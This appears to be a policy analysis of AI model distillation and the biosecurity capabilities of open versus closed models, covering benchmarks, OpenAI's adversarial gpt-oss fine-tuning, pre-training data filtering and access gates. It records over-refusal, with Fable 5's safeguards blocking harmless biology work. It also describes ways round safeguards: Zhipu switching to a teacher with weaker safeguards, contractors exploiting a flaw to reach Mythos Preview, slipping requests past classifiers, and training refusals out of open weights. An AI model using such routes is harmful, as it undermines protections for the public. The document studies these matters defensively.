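The advisory asks American developers to detect suspicious use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum in April, according to The Insider. Altering answers is subject to the trade-off between protection and usefulness that Javaheri and colleagues found. Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without knowing it.

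Congress and the White House have taken up the matter too. According to Interconnects, a bill has passed a congressional committee, an executive order pushes for action, and Congress is scrutinizing American companies that build on Chinese models. Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he worries that vague rules could make Chinese ones legally risky to use, which would hurt American academics and small companies most. He thinks that replacing those models would take more than six months and that Chinese labs would probably keep distilling anyway.

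He also passes on investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may benefit the American labs, because a company that relies on copying never learns the techniques it would need to take the lead. Cutting it off might slow it down at first but make it a stronger competitor later. The argument holds only if the Chinese labs depend on distillation, and K3's results are a reason to doubt that they do.

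China's Commerce Ministry has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, AP reported. Moonshot committed to publishing K3's full weights within two weeks of launch. Neither government could undo that release, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it.

### Why a short lag can't settle the cause

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. Such short lags look suspicious because a developer that spent much less would seem to need a shortcut to stay this close.

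Yet a lab could have the same lag whether or not it distills. A lab that waits for each new closed model, spends a month collecting its answers and then trains on them for three months will be four months behind. So will a second lab that never sees those answers but reads the same papers as the leaders, hires people from the same universities, and began its work on RL four months after they did. The second lab also benefits from knowing what the leaders have achieved, because it can skip some ideas that looked promising but led nowhere.

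The lag between the labs could be longer than four months, because outsiders can only date a closed model from its release, and its developer may have had it working for months before that. Scores on public tests can also make an open model look closer to the closed ones than users find it. Moonshot's model came near Fable 5 on many tests, but the company admits to "a noticeable gap in user experience".

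Changes in access would be more informative. If a developer cut off one lab and that lab's next models fell further behind while other labs' models didn't, the loss of distillation data would be the likely reason. A shorter lag in coding, where the labs collected a lot of text, than in subjects where they collected little would also suggest distillation. Neither test is conclusive, because labs change their base models and RL recipes at the same time, and reasoning learned from code can help in other subjects. Labs also put more of their own effort into coding than into most fields, which would shorten the lag there without any copying.

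How open-model developers keep up matters a great deal to a developer who wants to restrict a speciality. If they mainly train on closed models' answers, withholding those answers should lengthen the lag. If they rely mainly on their own work, they will match the speciality after about the same lag as now, even with the restriction.

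## Biology and chemistry: what open models reach without a restricted teacher

Whether open-model developers can match a restricted biology model through their own work depends on what we count as ability in biology. A model can outscore most biologists on a written test and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work.

### Four parts of biological competence

The first part is published knowledge. Researchers often test it with multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP-Bio, a public set that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for more sensitive knowledge.

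Practical troubleshooting means working out why an experiment failed and what to change, and it depends heavily on tacit knowledge. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do in biology, tests this skill with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about laboratory problems, some with images.

Biologists also search databases, run programs that predict a protein's shape, and write code to analyse results. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on computer tasks that used to require an experienced biologist, such as writing the code for a laboratory robot. SecureBio's ABLE tests agents on nine tasks in protein design. The RAND report *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can manage the first steps of using specialist biological software, which could reduce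 the expertise a user needs.

The last part is laboratory execution, the physical work of carrying out a procedure successfully. Testing a model alone can't measure how much it helps with this, so researchers have to study people working in a laboratory.

| Part of competence | Ways to test it | What a teacher model's text could add |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | WMDP-Bio | Little that a good base model or a search engine lacks |
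| Practical troubleshooting | VCT, ProtocolQA (questions on faulty protocols) | Possibly a lot, if the teacher has learned unpublished know-how |
| Tools and data | ABC-Bench, ABLE | Examples of using the tools, but not the data |
| Laboratory execution | Trials with people | Advice, but not manual skill |

Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power for some specialist tools. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, estimate that the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 cost only about $1 million to train at 2021 prices, and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The database of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. They think data is probably a strong bottleneck in general, but are unsure how much this varies between problems. Where data is the bottleneck, a chatbot's answers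 are a poor substitute because they can only describe measurements that somebody has already made.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) notes that a growing number of companies offer biological design tools through websites and APIs while keeping both the weights and the data private.

### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model good at biology

The most direct evidence on building the speciality comes from OpenAI. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, the company tested how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary who couldn't train such a model from scratch but understood RL, could collect specialist data, and had millions of dollars for computing. They then used OpenAI's own RL system to do what they thought this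 adversary would do.

OpenAI started from a nearly finished version of the 120B model and gave it more RL on biology, letting it search the web while it reasoned. The training questions came from public biology and chemistry benchmarks and from OpenAI's internal collections, including one on tacit knowledge built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI also added the browsing tasks it had used to train Deep Research and trained the model not to refuse.

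Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. To make more practice material, the team had o3 (OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time) insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. The project therefore had some help from a stronger closed model, but o3 was writing problems, much as Claude wrote training tasks for Zhipu, and gpt-oss had to learn to solve them through RL.

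The resulting model came close to o3. It was one point ahead on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and behind on the company's other biology tests. On four tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It fell short of human experts at debugging protocols, even after the extra training. Asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer didn't help on the two tests where the team tried it.

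It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the specialist training. The released model scored zero on one test only because it refused to answer, so part of the improvement came from the model answering at all. Before the extra training, gpt-oss was already significantly better than the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, a new test of laboratory problem-solving. Several training sets were public benchmarks similar to the tests, which may make the gains look more general than they were.

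Wallace and colleagues compared their model with three open-weight models, R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. They didn't give those three models the same training, which they acknowledge understates what the models could have done.

This result shows that a capable team can bring an open model roughly level with a leading closed one on biology questions without training it on the closed model's biology answers. I would be cautious about extending this to other teams, because OpenAI had its own RL software and a model that had already been through extensive RL. OpenAI also notes that assembling some of the datasets took more expertise than a novice would have. A leading Chinese lab might manage the same, but a small group probably couldn't.

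The protocol test is closer to laboratory practice than most of the others, and RL on questions the team could assemble left the largest shortfall there. If a closed model had expert troubleshooting ability, its answers to protocol questions would be more useful to a distiller than its answers to factual questions.

### How its comparison models have been overtaken

In 2025, o3 was a demanding standard. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that it scored 43.8% on the VCT, while expert virologists who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. In April 2026, SecureBio measured a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 52.0%. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biological risk, at which a model could give beginners meaningful help with known threats. When OpenAI published the gpt-oss study, it was already treating ChatGPT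 Agent as having reached that level.

Open models have also improved. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and found it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Kimi K3 followed later in July. The 2025 finding that an adversary's best version of gpt-oss was no better than o3 is therefore weak evidence of what the same effort would produce now. Somebody repeating the experiment could start from a much stronger open model and use a better open model to write the practice problems.

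### When the base model never learned the biology

The gpt-oss experiment started from a model that already had extensive biology knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text on sensitive biology from the pre-training data, then tried to teach the resulting models the missing material.

Their filter works in two stages. First, a program passes any document that contains fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which is more than 90% of the documents. A small classifier then checks whether each remaining document is actually about the unwanted topics. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing that training does. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and threw out every flagged document, including much harmless science. This removed 8.4% of the pre-training documents and 9.4% of those in a final stage that uses higher-quality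 text.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9B models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on WMDP-Bio but showed no loss of general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

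That result is directly relevant to distillation, because a distiller also tries to add knowledge through fine-tuning. At the average length of DeepSeek's training examples, 300 million tokens is about 56,000 answers. DeepSeek used only about 10,000 science examples to train R1's students, or about 55 million tokens if they were of average length. That much text can improve how a student reasons about biology it has already learned, but would probably leave large gaps in its knowledge if its base model had never learned the field.

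The comparison is rough. A model might learn faster from a teacher's answers to well-chosen questions than from ordinary documents, and a large lab can collect far more than 300 million tokens. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would exceed that total even if each contained only two tokens. The models in the experiment were also small and weakly trained. The unfiltered one scored only 50% on a test where guessing gives 25%. We don't know whether a model a hundred times larger would need as much training to learn the filtered material.

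A distiller can also avoid the problem by choosing a base model whose pre-training included the relevant biology. Partial filtering seems to make little difference. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues expected this to leave it behind o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in this way, but they found no clear deficit. A model trained on half as many papers about a subject may still encounter most of the important facts several times. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificial stories, in which later RL could build on material that made up a small share of the pre-training text, but not when the share was much smaller.

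O'Brien and colleagues found that even thoroughly filtered models could use the missing biology when the prompt contained it, as it would if the model had a search tool. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested held against further training combined with supplied text.

A student model that doesn't know some of the published literature can work from a paper in the prompt. It still has to judge which papers are relevant and whether to believe them, and a model with no background in the field will be worse at that. Gaps in background knowledge therefore matter for open-ended research, but only slightly for a question whose answer is in a single document.

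The value of such filtering is unproven outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the real-world effectiveness of safeguards for open-weight models a key gap in the evidence. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that in models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text, filtered knowledge may persist in a form that common techniques can recover.

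### A chemistry model with a published recipe

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, showed that a fairly small team could build a specialized scientific model from an open model. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, by Narayanan and colleagues, describes how they made this 24B model, called ether0.

The researchers started with Mistral-Small-24B, a general open-weight model, and gave it no extra pre-training in chemistry. They first fine-tuned it on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 so that it would think at length before answering. Then they used RL to train several specialists, each on its own group of chemistry tasks. They fine-tuned a single model on the specialists' correct reasoning and finished with RL on all the tasks together.

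The RL used 640,730 problems from 375 tasks, all based on experimental data. In a typical problem, the model has to propose a molecule with certain properties or predict the product of a reaction. Most answers are molecules written as a line of text, so a program can check them. Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 beat human experts and the frontier models of the time at designing molecules, and that it needed less data than earlier models built for a single chemistry task.

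The text from R1 gave ether0 a way of reasoning, and R1 was neither restricted nor specialized in chemistry. Most of ether0's chemistry skill must have come from the RL problems, which the team built from existing measurements. So distillation helped, but ether0 didn't need a closed chemistry model to learn from.

ether0's skill is also narrow. RL made it very good at the kind of question it was trained on, but FutureHouse warns that it has poor textbook knowledge and can confuse two common molecules when a user gives their names instead of their structures. FutureHouse also says the model offers no more help with practical know-how than a web search or another model of its size.

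The recipe should work best where there are many measured results and a program can grade the answers, as in parts of biology such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. Troubleshooting an experiment is harder to turn into RL tasks because someone has to know what went wrong. A developer could pay experts to write such cases, as OpenAI did for part of its biology data, but half a million of them would be extremely expensive.

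### How far open models trail in 2026

SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. The table gives the results on SecureBio's static tests, in which a model answers questions without carrying out a task.

| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5 score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% | None |
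| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with selected pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | Knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who took these tests except one, who answered only two of the World Class Biology questions. Experts usually answered only part of a test, so their scores aren't fully comparable with the model's.

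Estimates of how far open models trail on such questions are less precise. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models "around 4 months" ahead. It doesn't give the measure behind that figure, and the figure matches Epoch AI's estimate for capabilities in general, so it may not be a measurement of biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. The most recent assessment is in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an October interview with Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology. Her team tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models.

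These sources agree that the gap is small, but a lag in months doesn't measure how much less capable open models are. VCT scores allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's models gained about 8 points between o3 and GPT-5.5, released a year apart. At that rate, a lag of four to six months corresponds to about 3 or 4 points. An open model that far behind GPT-5.5 would score around 48%, more than twice the experts' average. This assumes that open models trail by as much in virology as they do elsewhere, which nobody seems to have shown. But the lag would have to be several times longer for them to score only as well as the experts.

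A lag in months may not mean much for rare expert knowledge. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.2 scored 56.2% and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2%, both above the newer GPT-5.5. However, the older models refused about 16% of the questions, and their scores exclude those refusals. Still, Kimi K3 did worse on Humanity's Last Exam than on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that open models may trail further on obscure knowledge than on the science most tests cover.

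#### Agentic tasks

None of those estimates separates question answering from agentic tasks, and there is less evidence on agentic tasks. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks, as other frontier models had. It did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on each task but set no new records. Its biological reasoning was strong, but it sometimes lost marks through simple mistakes with the tools, such as submitting a script with faulty indentation. On ABLE, it performed about as well as other frontier models once SecureBio accounted for refusals, but it refused so often that few usable results were left.

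These results cover only closed models, so we can't tell from them how far behind the open ones are. The indentation errors suggest that the tests partly measure ordinary software skill. Open-model developers already use RL heavily to train that skill, and K3 is close to Fable 5 on several software tests. I expect the gap on these biology tasks to be fairly close to the gap in agentic coding, and somewhat larger where a task needs specialist knowledge. An open model's scores on the same three tasks would be better evidence than this inference.

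In June 2026 SecureBio began publishing its scores on a public dashboard, running every model with identical settings. The dashboard covers static and agentic tests and combines them in a Bio Capabilities Index, calculated the same way as Epoch AI's general index. That should make the lag in biology easier to track, though a combined index can still hide a large gap in one area if the gap in another is small.

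Refusals complicate all these comparisons. If refused questions count as wrong, a closed model looks weaker than it is, and an open model that answers everything seems to have caught up. Leaving them out can make the closed model look stronger than it is, because the remaining questions may be easier. Claude Opus 4, for example, refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but outscored GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. Open and closed models differ much more in refusals than in ability. SecureBio reports that no open-weight model it tested refused as many as half of the dangerous prompts in its refusal test, while the closed model with the most refusals rejected nearly all of them.

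### Why test scores don't settle practical help

Static tests measure what a model knows when an expert has already written the question. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it properly, and decide whether to believe the answer. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* cites a 2026 study by Scale AI's research division in which biology novices using AI models scored 28% on the VCT. They beat the experts' 22% but scored only about half as high as the latest models did on their own (55–61%). The models' scores are higher than SecureBio's for GPT-5.5, perhaps because they come from a different version of the test.

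Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory. It gave 153 people with little experience in biology a set of tasks. About half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the other group.

Those numbers don't show that the models were useless. Finishing meant succeeding at every core task, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with about 76 people in each group and only 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Suppose each of three equally hard tasks has a 40% success rate and AI help raises it to 45%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 9.1%, or about two more people in a group of 76. Even if AI had doubled the completion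 rate to around 13%, a trial of this size would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of finding no statistically significant difference.

Individual tasks and their intermediate steps give better evidence, because about half the participants succeeded at them. People with AI help tended to get somewhat further. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site is fairly confident that the models didn't have a large effect, but the data fit well with either a modest benefit or none.

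One reason for the small effect was bad advice from the models. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the newspaper that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent mistakes, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. They concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle for the novices. These mistakes are hard to reconcile with the VCT scores, since some models of the same generation had beaten most experts on that test.

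The participants also may not have used the models well. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what went wrong with an experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Training participants better in how to use the models might have produced a larger effect. A longer trial might have too, because people learn a technique by repeating it.

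A distilled copy of a mid-2025 model would presumably have been no more useful to these novices than the original. It might have been less useful, because student models often reproduce a teacher's confidence more easily than its accuracy, and novices can't tell confident wrong answers from right ones until an experiment fails.

The trial doesn't show how much help today's models would give, closed or open, because both have improved a lot since mid-2025. It also covers only part of what a malicious user would have to do. Guerra, at RAND, describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process, with technical and operational barriers throughout.

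It also tested only beginners. A trained biologist can already do the manual work and is more likely to catch a wrong answer. Three specialists who spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 for SecureBio found that it could plan a series of experiments much like those in a real study not yet published. The model also misread a published paper and repeated the mistake until one of them pointed it out. They thought that because it gave general direction but withheld practical detail, it would be of limited value to novices but might still help experienced people, who need less detail.

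## Restricting a speciality: what blocked answers hold back

GPT-5.5 gave SecureBio's specialists general direction but withheld practical detail. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a policy that would have this effect. OpenAI trains its models to refuse plainly harmful requests. It also trains them to give the public high-level explanations of subjects with both good and bad uses, such as virology and genetic engineering, but not step-by-step instructions or help with failed laboratory work. Separate monitors block answers that look unsafe, and OpenAI may suspend the accounts of people who misuse its models.

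A distiller can still collect the high-level explanations, but a good open base model already contains most of that information. The practical help is more useful, because after OpenAI's extra training, gpt-oss still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

### Gates in use in 2026

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. According to the system card (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, initially for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same split for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

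Classifiers flag prompts to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation or building frontier AI, according to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*. In some of Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers flagged prompts instead. Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released* explains that API customers get a blocked response unless they set up a fallback themselves. A distiller can therefore collect Fable 5's answers in mathematics, most programming and any other subject the classifiers don't flag. For flagged prompts, they should get at most Opus 4.8's answer.

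Anthropic's earlier restrictions were narrower. It released Opus 4 in 2025 with blocks only on certain tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It added them because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Anthropic told reporters that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so their safeguards mostly covered material that might help novices (reported by WDBO). A distiller could have collected a good deal of advanced biology from those models, but they were weaker in the subject than Fable 5 is.

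Only approved users have access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil it or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. But in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, which gave them access for about two weeks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that biological misuse is unlikely but would worry most about distillation. At around 700 transcripts a day, the contractors could have collected 10,000 in those two weeks, roughly the minimum in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack.

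Anthropic also left a larger gap in its biology safeguards. For eleven months, the classifiers didn't run on conversations with the roughly 50,000 contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the company's August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. But a search for dangerous conversations wouldn't necessarily show whether someone had saved ordinary biology answers to train a model.

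In 2025, OpenAI said it was developing rules for giving biologists at vetted institutions its most helpful models for work on diagnostics, medical countermeasures and testing methods. Companies that offer biological design tools only through an API can similarly choose their customers. Outsiders would then see what the approved scientists publish, which usually leaves out failed suggestions and the reasons for rejecting them. An approved customer could still save the tool's predictions and train on them, so the provider would need to limit volume as well as check identities.

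The strictest restriction is not to release a model at all. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no current plans to release an internal model called Model 2. thezvi suggests that Model 2 could simply be specialised for internal work, so safety may not be the reason. Either way, outsiders can't collect its answers. They could still learn from it indirectly if Anthropic trained a public model on its text, or directly if they stole its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that closing the other routes makes theft more attractive, and that Anthropic doesn't claim its security would stop the most capable state attackers.

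A gate on a public model can let some answers through and still hinder distillation. If a classifier misses 1% of biology requests, a distiller who sends 100,000 gets 1,000 answers, as many examples as Muennighoff and colleagues used. But the pattern of 99,000 blocked requests would be hard to miss. Someone who wants to misuse the model directly may need far fewer answers. Anthropic argues that substantial help with a weapon would take repeated conversations, while thezvi objects that a group might be stuck on one point that a single conversation could resolve.

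### Zhipu's search for a less protected teacher

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to improve its models' cyber skills by distilling leading American models. Its researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. They first wanted Fable 5 to solve the challenges. Anthropic says its safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up.

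Zhipu then turned to the top model of another American lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic says the employees chose these models because they judged the safeguards weaker. It doesn't explain how it learned their reasons, and it has an interest in reporting that its newest safeguards work. Still, the change of teacher is a clear sign that the gate made Fable 5 less useful to Zhipu.

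Javaheri and colleagues cite this as a case where a safeguard reportedly foiled an attempt at distillation. That fairly describes what happened to Fable 5, but Zhipu kept its challenges and found another teacher. Anthropic reports no scores for GLM-5.3 with and without the resulting text, so we don't know whether changing teachers hurt GLM-5.3's performance. The security blogger who summarised the Risk Report thinks GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos 5, but calls this an opinion and gives no test results.

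Suppose a lab could bring its model to 70 on a cyber test using text from teacher A, 67 using text from teacher B, and 60 with no closed teacher at all. Write s(A), s(B) and s₀ for these scores. The lab will choose whichever route works best:

best result = max[s₀, s(A), s(B)]

A gate that completely blocks A's cyber answers lowers the lab's best result from 70 to 67, the score it can reach using B. A gate on B alone has no effect, because the lab uses A. Gates on both lower the result to 60, which the lab can reach by itself, so no gate can lower it further. A's developer can therefore protect its 3-point advantage over B with its own gate, but protecting the other 7 points also requires a gate on B.

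The weaker teacher may belong to the same company. According to the security blog, as of mid-July Anthropic summarised the text that agents write between tool calls only for Fable 5, so its older models exposed more of their working. A weaker model can still be a good teacher, as QwQ was for Guha and colleagues.

When two models offer the same speciality, each developer has a reason to relax its own restrictions, because blocking one model makes little difference while the other is available. The Risk Report considers both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk given other developers' models. Marginal risk helps predict what one release will change. But if every company loosens its safeguards because the others' are loose, each may be right that its own effect is small, while together they make the speciality much easier to copy.

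Zhipu could probably also do more without a teacher in cyber than in laboratory biology. A program can check whether a model has found the hidden text in a capture-the-flag challenge, so Zhipu can run RL on the same challenges. Laboratory troubleshooting has no such automatic check. In the example, this would make s₀ lower and a teacher's answers more valuable. The lack of a check would also make gates more effective in biology, provided every comparable teacher has one.

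### Anthropic's claim about transfer from other subjects

Even if every teacher model's biology answers were restricted, a distiller could still collect text on mathematics, code and other subjects. Anthropic claims in its September report that a model distilled from a frontier model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities" in biology or cyber, even if the collected exchanges contain little about either.

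It gives no numbers or experimental design to support the claim. Section 5.1.1 of the August Risk Report covers related tests of Anthropic's defences against distillation, but neither the security blog's account nor thezvi's commentary gives the size of any gain. We also don't know what share of the training transcripts was about biology or which models Anthropic trained.

The mixed biology results for Anthropic's defences are inconclusive. If students gained a lot in biology whether or not Anthropic had summarised the teacher's reasoning, that would support the claim and count against the defences. If they gained very little in either case, the defences had hardly any gain to remove, and random variation could have produced the mixed results.

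Researchers could test the claim by training copies of one open base model on equal amounts of different text and giving them the same biology test. The scores below are invented.

| Text used for training | Biology score |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| An open model's answers, without biology | 36 |
| A frontier model's answers, without biology | 38 |
| A frontier model's answers, including biology | 44 |

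In this example, the frontier model's general text raises the score by 8 points, so Anthropic's claim is true. But an open model's text would have added 6 of those points, so only 2 depend on the closed teacher. Adding biology answers raises the score by another 6 points, which a gate would hold back. Anthropic's claim would still be true if the biology answers added nothing.

The researchers would need to remove biology from the general text thoroughly, because customers ask about it while writing code or analysing data. They should count refusals separately and repeat the tests after RL, because RL could enlarge or remove the differences. The tests would need to include practical troubleshooting and work with tools as well as written science questions.

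A single run would not be enough. On a test the size of the Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions), the difference between two models that each score about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points. Comparing their answers question by question would narrow that margin, and so would training several copies on each kind of text. Anthropic could publish such results without releasing the transcripts or any hazardous answers.

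### How general reasoning could help in biology

Anthropic's proposed explanation is that a model uses general reasoning in nearly every task, so a student that learns to reason better also improves in subjects its distillation data didn't cover. The student would still need some knowledge of those subjects, which it could get from pre-training.

In a harmless example, a student scientist measures the protein in several samples with a dye that changes colour. Every sample reads high, including one that contains no protein. Someone who reasons carefully will see that protein can't be the whole explanation and look for something all the samples share. It then helps to know the published fact that some detergents react with the dye. A base model may know this fact but fail to think of it, while a model that has learned from mathematics and code to test one explanation after another may think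 of it.

Experience may add knowledge that general reasoning and the published fact don't supply. A technician in that laboratory might know that a particular batch of tubes often carries traces of detergent. A student model would not learn this from a teacher model's mathematics text.

Most real tasks mix both kinds of step. Suppose a task has six steps that need only general reasoning and two that need specialist judgment, and the model has to get all eight right. If its chance of success is g on each general step and h on each specialist step, its chance of completing the task is g⁶h². The table uses invented values.

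| Teacher text | General step, g | Specialist step, h | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 7% |
| General only | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| Specialist only | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Both | 95% | 80% | 47% |

In this example, general text nearly triples the student's success rate to 18%, as one would expect from Anthropic's claim. Adding the specialist text would raise it to 47%, but the same text adds only about 10 percentage points for a student that hasn't learned the general reasoning. So general distillation can make a student better at biology and also make the blocked answers more useful to it.

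DeepSeek's 32B student got better at science from text that was mostly about other subjects, but a student also needs background knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show. No published experiment measures how much general text from a frontier model improves a student's ability to make the judgments that experienced biologists make in the laboratory.

Blocking answers is most likely to hold back the tacit knowledge and practical judgment that come from handling many cases. In cyber, an AI lab can replace some of this experience by letting its model attack practice systems. In biology, it would need laboratory results or experts' time, which cost more and take longer to collect.

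### Why the student loses the teacher's safeguards

Most of a closed model's safeguards operate outside the text it returns. The developer runs classifiers and monitors on its servers, checks users' identities and suspends accounts. A student model trained on the answers learns none of these safeguards, and anyone running it on their own computer can use it without going through the teacher's service.

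Refusals can transfer, because a model writes them as text. The 2023 imitation models learned to decline requests much as ChatGPT did. But a distiller who wants skill in coding or biology has no reason to keep refusals in the training set, and text about mathematics contains hardly any. If a classifier blocks a request and returns an error, the teacher may not have written a refusal for the student to copy.

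Anthropic has become less careful in its statements about whether safeguards survive distillation. In February, it wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and in September it said flatly that safeguards do not transfer. The February wording is better, since a distiller could choose to keep the refusals or train new ones into the student model. Once the weights are public, however, anyone with the skill can train the refusals away.

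A student can therefore be more dangerous than a teacher that scores higher on every test. If the teacher would get 60% of the steps in a harmful project right but refuses to help, and the student gets 45% right and answers everything, a malicious user will choose the student.

### What legitimate biologists lose

The same block stops a vaccine researcher who needs help with a virus. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's safeguards are "stricter than would be ideal" and sometimes stop harmless requests. Research that could make a pathogen more dangerous may also lead to better treatments, so even with a perfectly accurate classifier, Anthropic would still have to decide which useful research to block.

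According to Natural20, Anthropic says that Fable 5 hands over to another model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate for biologists could be much higher. If they account for 3% of sessions, every one of theirs could trigger the fallback and the average could still be below 5%. A rate for biology sessions alone would be more informative, especially if it separated brief questions from long projects. A single blocked step can ruin an automated analysis that runs for hours if the scientist hasn't arranged a fallback.

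Giving approved scientists a less restricted model reduces the harm that blocked answers do to research, but the remaining harm falls unevenly. A large institute can employ somebody to handle applications and security requirements. A small company or a university group in a poorer country may wait longer or never qualify, even if its work is just as safe. Their scientists could use an open model instead, which would give its developers more reason to make it good at biology.

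### What a delay of months can buy

Blocking answers also prevents people from misusing the closed model directly, which is useful even if open models may reach the restricted ability a few months later through their developers' own work. Suppose open models would catch up in four months if their developers could train on the closed model's biology answers, and in five if they couldn't. Blocking those answers would make a malicious user wait five months for an ability they would otherwise have on the day of release, and only one of those months depends on how well distillation works.

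The restriction delays a malicious user only until a comparable model, open or closed, becomes available without effective safeguards, so there is no delay if another company already sells one.

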